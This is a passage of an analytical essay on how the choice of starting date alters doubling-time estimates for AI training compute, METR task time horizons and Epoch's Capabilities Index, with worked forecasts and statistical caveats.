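| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 (from 2015) |

The starting date explains none of the difference between the two figures, because both count from 2012. Starting in 2010 instead changes the long-run estimate of the doubling time only from 5.7 to 5.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because researchers were already training networks on graphics processors before AlexNet, and speech recognition groups were already turning to deep learning. A much earlier start gives a slower pace, with compute doubling every 14 months on average from 1952 to 2022.

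The end date accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the two studies, measured in doublings per year. With the same database and start date, moving the end from December 2017 to February 2022 lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, describes analyses based on the 2018 figure as biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two. That criticism is fair for analyses that applied the figure to later years. For 2012 to 2017, an estimate based on twice as many systems was close to the 2018 figure, though with a wide interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months.

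The choice of runs matters too, but its effect changes direction. Up to the end of 2017 the largest runs doubled every 3.0 months and the others every 4.5, so a study that looked only at the largest runs would report faster growth. After 2017 the largest runs doubled every 8.7 months and the others every 4.2, so the same rule would report slower growth. (Only seven large runs fall in the earlier window, and 15 in the later one.)

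In the column for all systems, the doubling time over the full period, 5.7 months, is longer than in either part. This can happen because each window has its own fitted line. The first line ends at about 10^21 operations, and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. AlphaGo's successors raise the end of the first line, while the second window contains many more modest systems. Splitting the data at the end of 2017 therefore produces two fast trends separated by a fall that neither slope includes.

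Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations. Either there was one trend, which slowed after 2017, or the large runs formed a separate trend and Amodei and Hernandez mixed the two. They favour separate trends, because this fits the years after 2017 better and because the large projects involved a sharp jump in spending. By one estimate, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million. But they first picked out the large runs by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their picks, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Separating out exceptional cases after seeing the data will naturally make the remaining cases look regular.

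### Epoch AI's later estimates

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for the years since 2010, up from 98. It found that training compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, close to the earlier result. For the period since February 2022, it found growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Those two years of data were therefore compatible with both a severe slowdown and a return to the pace of 2012–2017.

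Epoch AI also tested whether the growth rate had changed. It compared steady exponential growth with a trend that bends once, one that also jumps, and one that accelerates continuously, using a score that penalizes extra complexity. For notable models in general, steady growth scored slightly better. But when Epoch AI refitted the trends to random resamples of the data, the bent trend scored better in 42% of them. The 90% interval for the best-fitting date of the bend ran from November 2013 to October 2023, which covers most of the dataset. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

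The results for frontier models were clearer. Epoch AI now defined these as models among the ten largest by training compute at their release, a definition less sensitive to outliers than the cut-off it used in 2022. In every resample, a change in growth rate around 2018 fitted the data better than steady growth. Training compute grew an average of 5.3-fold a year over the whole period from 2010, but 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning used far less compute than was available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

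Even this result depends on whether it includes two runs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The 4.2-fold figure excludes them as atypical because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3-fold. The two runs make growth look faster in a window that ends with them and slower in one that begins with them.

The starting date matters as much for language models as it did in the invented series. Epoch AI found that training compute for the ten largest language models grew about tenfold a year counting from June 2017, but fivefold counting from mid-2020. Language models began small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around the release of GPT-3, so the earlier start includes a one-time catch-up. Choosing a narrower group of models can also change the growth rate. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew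 10.9-fold a year, compared with 5.3-fold for all of the company's largest models, but the flagship figure comes from only five models.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the newest estimate, the fivefold yearly growth since 2020 mentioned earlier, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate covers the five largest language models at any time, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4, and used about 25 times as much compute, which is a doubling every six months. Any larger runs that companies have kept secret would make the true rate faster.

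### Forecasting GPT-4

GPT-4 allows a check on the rates of 2018 and 2022. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, compared with about 1.6 × 10^23 (1,860 petaflop/s-days) for AlphaGo Zero.

At 3.4 months per doubling, compute doubles 19 times in those 65 months and grows about 570,000-fold. At six months per doubling, the rounded figure from the 2022 paper, it doubles almost 11 times and grows about 1,800-fold. The table also shows the same calculation starting from AlexNet and from GPT-3, whose training took 3 × 10^23 operations. It gives the miss in powers of ten, so a miss of 1 means a factor of ten.

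| Starting run | Forecast at 3.4 months | Miss | Forecast at 6 months | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 7 × 10^28 | 3.6 too high | 1 × 10^24 | 1.3 too low |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 9 × 10^28 | 3.7 too high | 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 too high |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 too high | 1.5 × 10^25 | 0.1 too low |

Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the 2018 rate overshoots GPT-4 by a factor of about 4,600 and the six-month rate by a factor of 15. No plausible error in the estimate for GPT-4 could rescue the faster forecast. (The gap is much wider than Lyzhov's because Lyzhov measured from the trend line in the 2018 chart and this calculation starts from its highest point.)

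The six-month forecast is much more accurate when it starts from GPT-3, so AlphaGo Zero's exceptional size accounts for much of its error. The choice of starting run has an equally large effect on descriptions of the past. Measured up to GPT-4, compute doubled every 5.0 months from AlexNet, every 9.3 months from AlphaGo Zero, and every 5.6 months from GPT-3.

The doubling time measured from AlphaGo Zero is close to the 9.9 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for the largest runs. Extending their rate from AlphaGo Zero gives 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter below the estimate for GPT-4. This gives some support for treating the largest runs as a separate group, but the team fitted the rate to data up to early 2022, so only the last year of the forecast tested it.

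A forecaster in 2017 did not have the six-month rate either. Epoch AI examined what someone could have known by mid-2020, using only models released before GPT-3. The training compute of notable models had grown 3.2-fold a year, and that of frontier models 6.9-fold. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations for March 2023. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between these two projections, but they differ by a factor of nine.

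### What the 2018 authors predicted

Amodei and Hernandez never forecast a model of 9 × 10^28 operations. In the post, OpenAI said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term. It thought growth could last several more years with enough economic incentive, but expected costs to limit it eventually. It also warned that past trends could not show how long this one would last. In 2020 Hernandez told 80,000 Hours that the result had moved him modestly towards expecting more progress in AI, but that he did not think there was a definitive case.

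Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further. Carey reports that he told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for the next five years on proven hardware. Those five years ended in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4, so the check above does count against this prediction. According to Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019), Brockman also used the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible. Garfinkel replied that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. One reason, which Hernandez acknowledged, is that if compute was driving much of the progress, progress would slow once compute stopped growing rapidly.

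One defence of the 3.4-month figure is that only a short period of data was available. Deep learning was less than six years old when the post appeared. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies could not have separated the largest runs from the rest, because the large-scale trend had only just emerged.

The longer 2019 series would have given a smaller error. Extending its old two-year doubling time from AlphaGo Zero gives an estimate for GPT-4 that is about 20 times too low. Averaging the slow and fast periods from 1959 to 2017 gives a doubling time of about 16 months and an estimate about seven times too low. Both are closer than the estimate from the trend since 2012, which is 4,600 times too high, but there was no good reason to expect growth at either rate. The averaged rate does best only because it happens to be closer to the 9.3-month doubling time that followed.

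Costs gave better evidence that the growth from 2012 to 2018 could not last than a different starting date did. In *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Hernandez attributed about an 8-fold increase in training compute over that period to cheaper computing and a further increase of about 40,000-fold to higher spending. Developers could go from a pair of graphics cards to a multimillion-dollar project once, but repeating that increase would soon require more money than any company has. Hernandez estimated that yearly growth in spending had slowed from about 8-fold to between 2-fold and 4-fold.

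In July 2018, Carey argued that rising costs would limit how long the trend could last. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and calculated that, if the trend held, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, a model of the size that the 3.4-month doubling trend predicted for March 2023 would have cost roughly $80 to $600 billion. Carey assumed that the richest companies could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, so they could afford to keep up with the trend for only 3.5 to 4.5 years. He presented these limits as upper bounds, and growth in the largest runs slowed long before it reached them.

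## METR's time horizons counted from 2019, 2023 and 2024

Growth in training compute does not show what the resulting models can do. METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure that. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for it: 197 days counting from 2019, 131 days counting from 2023, and 89 days counting from 2024. Extrapolating from the same model to the same target at the slowest and fastest of these rates gives dates almost eighteen months apart.

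### How METR estimates a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR first recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most with several years of experience, and timed them on its tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks, ranging from some that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, to others that take hours, such as speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or an estimate by METR's researchers where they had no usable times.

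AI models then attempt every task about eight times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β describe the model. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

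The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and a model usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. It is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

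METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a least-squares line. The first published fit, for 2019 to early 2025, had a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR trusts the slope more than any single horizon because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises all models' horizons together, but this reasoning only works while the suite stays the same.

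### Three doubling times in one table

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows the doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Counted from | Older suite (TH1) | New suite (TH1.1) | Growth a year, new suite |
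|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The new suite barely changed the doubling time since 2019, but it shortened the other two by about a fifth. One reason is that the long series combines results from both suites. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, because the software that lets models use tools would have needed major changes. Both versions of the long trend therefore include the old horizons for these models, so the closeness of the two doubling times, 195.8 and 196.5 days, is weaker evidence that the suites agree than it appears.

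The other reason is the position of the revised models in each series. On the new tasks, the original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and a later GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. GPT-4 is at the beginning of the series since 2023 and the other two models are at the end, so all these revisions make the line steeper. In the series since 2019, GPT-4 is in the middle, so lowering its horizon mostly makes the points fit a straight line less well.

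The doubling time is also shorter from a later start when it is calculated from only the first and last models. From GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds in February 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled every 189 days on the old suite and every 187 days on the stitched series. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 172 days on the old suite and every 151 days on the new one.

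METR describes the change in the slope since 2023 as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time became about 20% shorter, but that means 26% more doublings a year and raises yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of this apparent speed-up comes from a change in what METR measures.

METR's confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about the starting date. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and attempts, so they show how much the estimate might change with different tasks. The interval for the new slope since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Treating that as the full range of plausible rates would rule out 88.6 and 196.5 days, which are both in the same table.

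A reasonable technical argument for starting in 2023 is that the earliest models' horizons depend on single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, while later models' horizons depend on tasks that require using tools over many steps. METR's original paper reports a jump in success rates at the boundary between the two kinds of task. To check whether this mattered, the researchers fitted the trend for 2023 to 2025 without the single-step tasks. Growth was about 20% faster than in the full series, which they considered close enough to say that the trends agreed. In the January 2026 table, growth since 2023 is 50% faster than growth since 2019, so the case that the trends agree is now weaker.

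### From five hours to a working month

The original paper uses 167 hours as a working month. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, so the number of doublings still needed was

log2(167 × 60 / 320) = 4.97

Multiplying by each doubling time gives these dates:

| Slope counted from | Days needed | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 976 | July 2028 |
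| 2023 | 650 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 440 | February 2027 |

Each row uses the same model, target and assumption of exponential growth. The dates differ only because the slopes are measured from different starting years.

The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is uncertain, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. With the slope since 2023, the low end gives January 2028 and the high end gives April 2027. These dates are nine months apart, about half the range that comes from changing the starting date. In the original paper, METR forecast a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so even the slowest row in the table is near the early end of that forecast.

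All three dates also depend on tasks longer than any METR had tested. No task in TH1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A working month is more than five times as long as the longest task, so the calculation assumes that whatever made models better at five-hour tasks will also make them better at month-long ones.

### How the forecasts compare with later models

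METR did not use models released after Claude Opus 4.5 to fit the January slopes, so those models can test the slopes. The next table extends each slope from Claude Opus 4.5 to the month of a later model's release, and its last column gives the reported horizon in hours.

| Model | From 2019 | From 2023 | From 2024 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.4 | 12 |
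| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 15.2 | 16 or more |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 14 | 24 | 49 | about 40 |

The trend since 2024 comes closest to Claude Opus 4.6's measured time horizon, but the measurement is too imprecise to rule out any of the three trends. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so it failed too few for METR to tell where its limit was. Lee concluded in April that the recent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

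In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much such estimates depend on the modelling. It had just lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% after correcting a mistake that made the fitted curves too shallow. (The forecasts in the table start from the uncorrected 320 minutes, so they are somewhat too high.) Several choices that METR considers reasonable would lower the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 further. Using only tasks that METR has kept private cuts it from 12 hours to a little over 7. Other reasonable curves lower recent horizons by up to 35%.

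METR's curve fitting can give a strictly better model a shorter time horizon. In one experiment, METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without unexpected failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper, so it crosses the 50% line at a shorter task length.

Errors of this kind change the doubling time more when the trend starts later. Suppose the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 35% below the reported one. The doubling time since GPT-2, calculated from end points, would lengthen by 5%, from 177 to 185 days. The doubling time since GPT-4 would lengthen from 138 to 150 days. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, would lengthen by 21%, from 97 to 117 days.

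The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is even less informative. METR added the model to its page in May 2026, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. A reading of 16 hours or more therefore means that the model was near or beyond the limit of what the suite can reliably measure. The reading is some evidence against the slope since 2019, which implied less than nine hours, but we can't tell from it whether the true value was 16 hours or 30.

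METR extended the scale in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues dated 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

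If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every 97 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The slope since 2024 predicted 49 hours, about a fifth too high. The slope since 2023 gave a prediction 40% too low, and the slope since 2019 gave barely a third of the reported value. This is the best evidence so far that the recent slope predicted 2026 better than the long one. However, it compares results from two task suites, and "about a working week" is a loose figure from secondhand reports.

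News reports can also lose the starting date. Newsroom America and Faisal both describe METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but that chart, fitted from 2019, had a doubling time of about seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for the period since 2023. Comparing four months with the new figure of 3.6 months suggests a slight acceleration, while comparing seven with 3.6 suggests that the pace has nearly doubled. Neither comparison is sound unless the two figures cover comparable periods, and Faisal doesn't say when the period for the 3.6-month figure begins.

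The choice of slope matters less when the working-month forecast is restarted from GPT-6 Astra, because only about two doublings remain. The slope since 2024 gives March 2027, the slope since 2023 gives the end of May, and the slope since 2019 gives October. The earliest and latest dates are now about seven months apart, down from almost eighteen.

### Will the recent slope last?

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", argues for taking the recent slope seriously. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and says the current rate suggests AGI in about three years. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 110 days, which matches the 3.6 months reported in November and falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

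The post nevertheless predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training software rewards successful attempts. Developers could increase RL very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing budget. If RL starts at 1% of training compute, raising its share to 50% multiplies RL compute by 50, on top of any growth in the total budget. After that, RL can't grow much faster than the budget. On this view, the slope since 2024 includes a one-time catch-up, like the one that made language models' training compute grow so quickly before 2020.

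This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the general point that trends end, because it gives a specific cause and date. If the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is right, the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. It could still come by the end of 2027, as forecast, and a doubling time averaged over several years would take a while to reflect a recent slowdown.

An earlier argument from RL shows how hard it is to predict when progress will speed up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. Six months later, METR estimated a 12-hour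 horizon for Claude Opus 4.6.

Doubling-time estimates for single years are also unstable. Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. METR's original paper gives 143 days for models released in 2024, which is 42 days shorter than Greenblatt's estimate for roughly the same period.

Cybersecurity tests show a similar pattern. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. It revised this to 4.7 months when counting from late 2024, about when the first reasoning models appeared, which raised the yearly growth estimate from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The institute uses different tasks from METR, so METR's acceleration is less likely to come only from its choice of tasks. But both organisations test many of the same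 models, and cybersecurity tasks, like METR's, usually have a clear success condition. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found evidence of acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where checking answers automatically makes reinforcement learning easier.

METR's November update included some tasks without such a check. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers reviewed new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A slope fitted to checkable tasks may therefore describe progress in programming accurately but forecast progress in research poorly, whichever year it starts from.

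### The sigmoid hypothesis

A February 2026 paper raises a different objection, that the horizons may be following a sigmoid. This curve grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off. If so, no starting date gives a slope that can be extended indefinitely.

The simplest sigmoid has a ceiling L, and its growth rate at horizon h is

growth rate = k × (1 − h/L)

where k is the rate at the very beginning. When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%, which is far too little to detect in METR's noisy data. Growth has halved by the time the horizon reaches half the ceiling, and this is also the point where the curve bends.

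METR says on its page that it doesn't fit a sigmoid because it sees no evidence of slowing. The early part of a sigmoid also looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to trust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

Later models rule out some versions of the sigmoid. If horizons follow the simple sigmoid above and had already passed its inflection point when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, then the ceiling is below 640 minutes, or less than 11 hours. The reported horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are all higher. The Opus 4.6 figure might be a measurement error, given its interval of 5 to 66 hours, but a horizon of a working week is hard to reconcile with an 11-hour limit. A sigmoid with a ceiling of several months remains possible, and it would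 look almost the same as METR's exponential over the range measured so far.

### The flatter 80% horizon

A model that fails half the time is not much use for work that nobody checks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR's chart says nothing about performance at 95% or 99%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds four times in five. It follows from the same fitted curve:

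80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days rather than every 207. If that gap stays constant, requiring 80% success delays a forecast without changing its slope. A fivefold gap equals 2.3 doublings, which postpones the forecast date for a one-working-month horizon by about fifteen months using the slope since 2019, or about seven using the slope since 2024.

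The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widened in 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives 80% horizons of 20 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, against a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Between April and November 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every 137 days, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would take about 17 months to double it.

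METR's March 2026 analysis suggests that part of the difference came from fitting a logistic curve. Models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and such failures are extremely unlikely under a logistic curve. Fitting them makes the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Reasonable alternative curves raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the estimated task lengths push the two horizons apart in the same way.

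The slow stretch also disappears over a longer window. Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours. From o3, a year earlier, to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon doubled about every 99 days, close to the rate for the 50% horizon since 2024. This figure is approximate because the suite changed in between, but the flat months of 2025 were clearly a poor guide to later growth.

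Naam himself thinks these benchmark horizons are misleading. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tools and ambiguous requests. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains enough data for a rough check. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two groups, with each placed at the geometric mean of its time range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling about every five months.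 The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a pace at which doubling would take more than a year and a half.

Most of these values lie outside the range of the two groups, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that Naam is right about reliable work at OpenAI, but that growth at the 50% success rate fell between METR's slope since 2019 and its slope since 2023. Both sides can cite the same company's data because they use different success rates.

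### Whether equal steps are equally hard

METR's trend lines treat every tenfold increase in task length as the same amount of progress. A statistical paper from October 2026 reports that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is easier for AI models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

This matters particularly for a trend that starts with GPT-4, whose horizon of 3.5 minutes is near the bottom of the easier step. Suppose the easier step, from 3 to 30 minutes, requires 10 units of improvement and the harder one, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, requires 15. If models improve by a steady 10 units a year, the first step takes 12 months and the second takes 18. The horizon's doubling time lengthens from 3.6 to 5.4 months, although the pace of improvement is constant. A forecaster who fitted a line to the easier step would expect models to reach 5 hours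 six months too soon.

The actual horizons grew faster over time instead. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the horizon rose from 3.5 to about 40 minutes, doubling every 180 days. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, it rose to 320 minutes, doubling every 118 days. Models therefore crossed most of the harder step faster than they had crossed the easier one. Correcting for the uneven scale would make this acceleration larger, so the unevenness can't explain it.

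The finding is less encouraging for forecasts. If each further tenfold step is harder than the last, extending a straight line from five hours to a working month means assuming that improvement will keep speeding up. The reported jump to a working week in 2026 suggests that improvement did speed up for a while, or that the scale becomes more even above five hours. The October result covers only the range up to five hours, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

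METR had already seen how much the difficulty scale can affect the slope. In its original paper, it repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems whose completion times were estimated by annotators. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on those problems, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. METR suspects that the annotators, who had in mind programmers familiar with the code, underestimated how long the easy problems would take an outside contractor. Such underestimates lower the horizons of weak models most, which steepens the trend even though each model has solved the same problems.

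## Epoch's capability index and the date of the 2024 acceleration

METR chose the three calendar years from which it measures doubling times. Another approach is to estimate from the data the date when the trend changed, called a breakpoint, and measure from there. Epoch AI has looked for a breakpoint in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single score for each model. Its three analyses all find faster progress since 2024, but they differ on whether the change came in April or September and on how much of it was a one-time jump.

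### One scale for many benchmarks

Single benchmarks rarely last long enough to show a trend. Current models get nearly full marks on the tests that separated the models of 2021, and the models of 2021 would have scored about zero on today's hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way of joining the tests together, which became the basis of the ECI. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

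expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

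Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one. Model B scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, and model C scores 88% on the hard one. With this slope, a score of 88% means a model's capability is 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore 20 points above A, and C is 20 points above B and 40 points above A.

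Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that later models are better.

The ECI's scale has no natural zero or unit. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 in the original paper, but the ECI sets it at 150. The other anchor is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set at 130. That doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, because a different zero would give a different percentage. Progress on the index is therefore measured in points a year, as with chess ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, so the rate between them is 17.7 points a year by definition, and it is informative only when compared with the rate in other periods. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likewise calls the slope of a trend meaningless in itself, and treats only relative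 changes in slope as evidence of faster or slower progress.

### A break in April 2024

For its first analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 by accepting older models with as few as three benchmark scores. Of the 149 models up to December 2025, it kept the 17 that had set a new record on release. It then used piecewise linear regression, which fits a line that can bend:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t*)

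Here t is the date and t* is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The fitted growth rate was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero turns it back into a straight line. Random scatter alone will usually make some bend look useful. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by charging for every extra number that a fit estimates:

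BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of observations, k is the number of estimated parameters, and a lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four. With 17 observations, each parameter adds ln(17), or about 2.8, to the BIC, so the bent line has a lower BIC only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by more than 28%. It cut the sum by 42%, and the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI calculates that the data are 5.7 times as likely under the bent line as under the straight one. Someone who had thought the two lines equally likely should now give the bent line a probability of about 85%.

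The penalty is probably too small, because it counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter although Epoch AI searched thousands of dates for the best one. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a break in the same month, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. When they tested their method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This shows how easily fitting a line with a free breakpoint can produce a false acceleration, but the 38% rate does not carry over directly to the later analysis, because their test used the ratio of the two slopes rather than the BIC.

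The breakpoint date of 8 April 2024 is very uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% intervals were March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint and 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up. The estimate also depends on how a single model is dated. In the first analysis, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has a score of 132.3 and is dated to May 2024. A later edition of the index lists two versions of the model separately, with scores of 127.2 for the May version and 132.7 for the September version. Moving the higher score to September shifts the best-fitting break to early May.

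METR's time horizons don't date the change any more precisely. One forum reanalysis removed a random fifth of the record-setting models, re-estimated the date of the bend, and repeated this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from the start of January 2023 to mid-May 2024, with a median in late April 2024. Epoch AI put the break in METR's data in October 2024. Korenblit's refit, which allowed for errors in METR's estimates of task length, put it in early 2024, but a straight line fitted almost as well.

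### A jump or a faster climb

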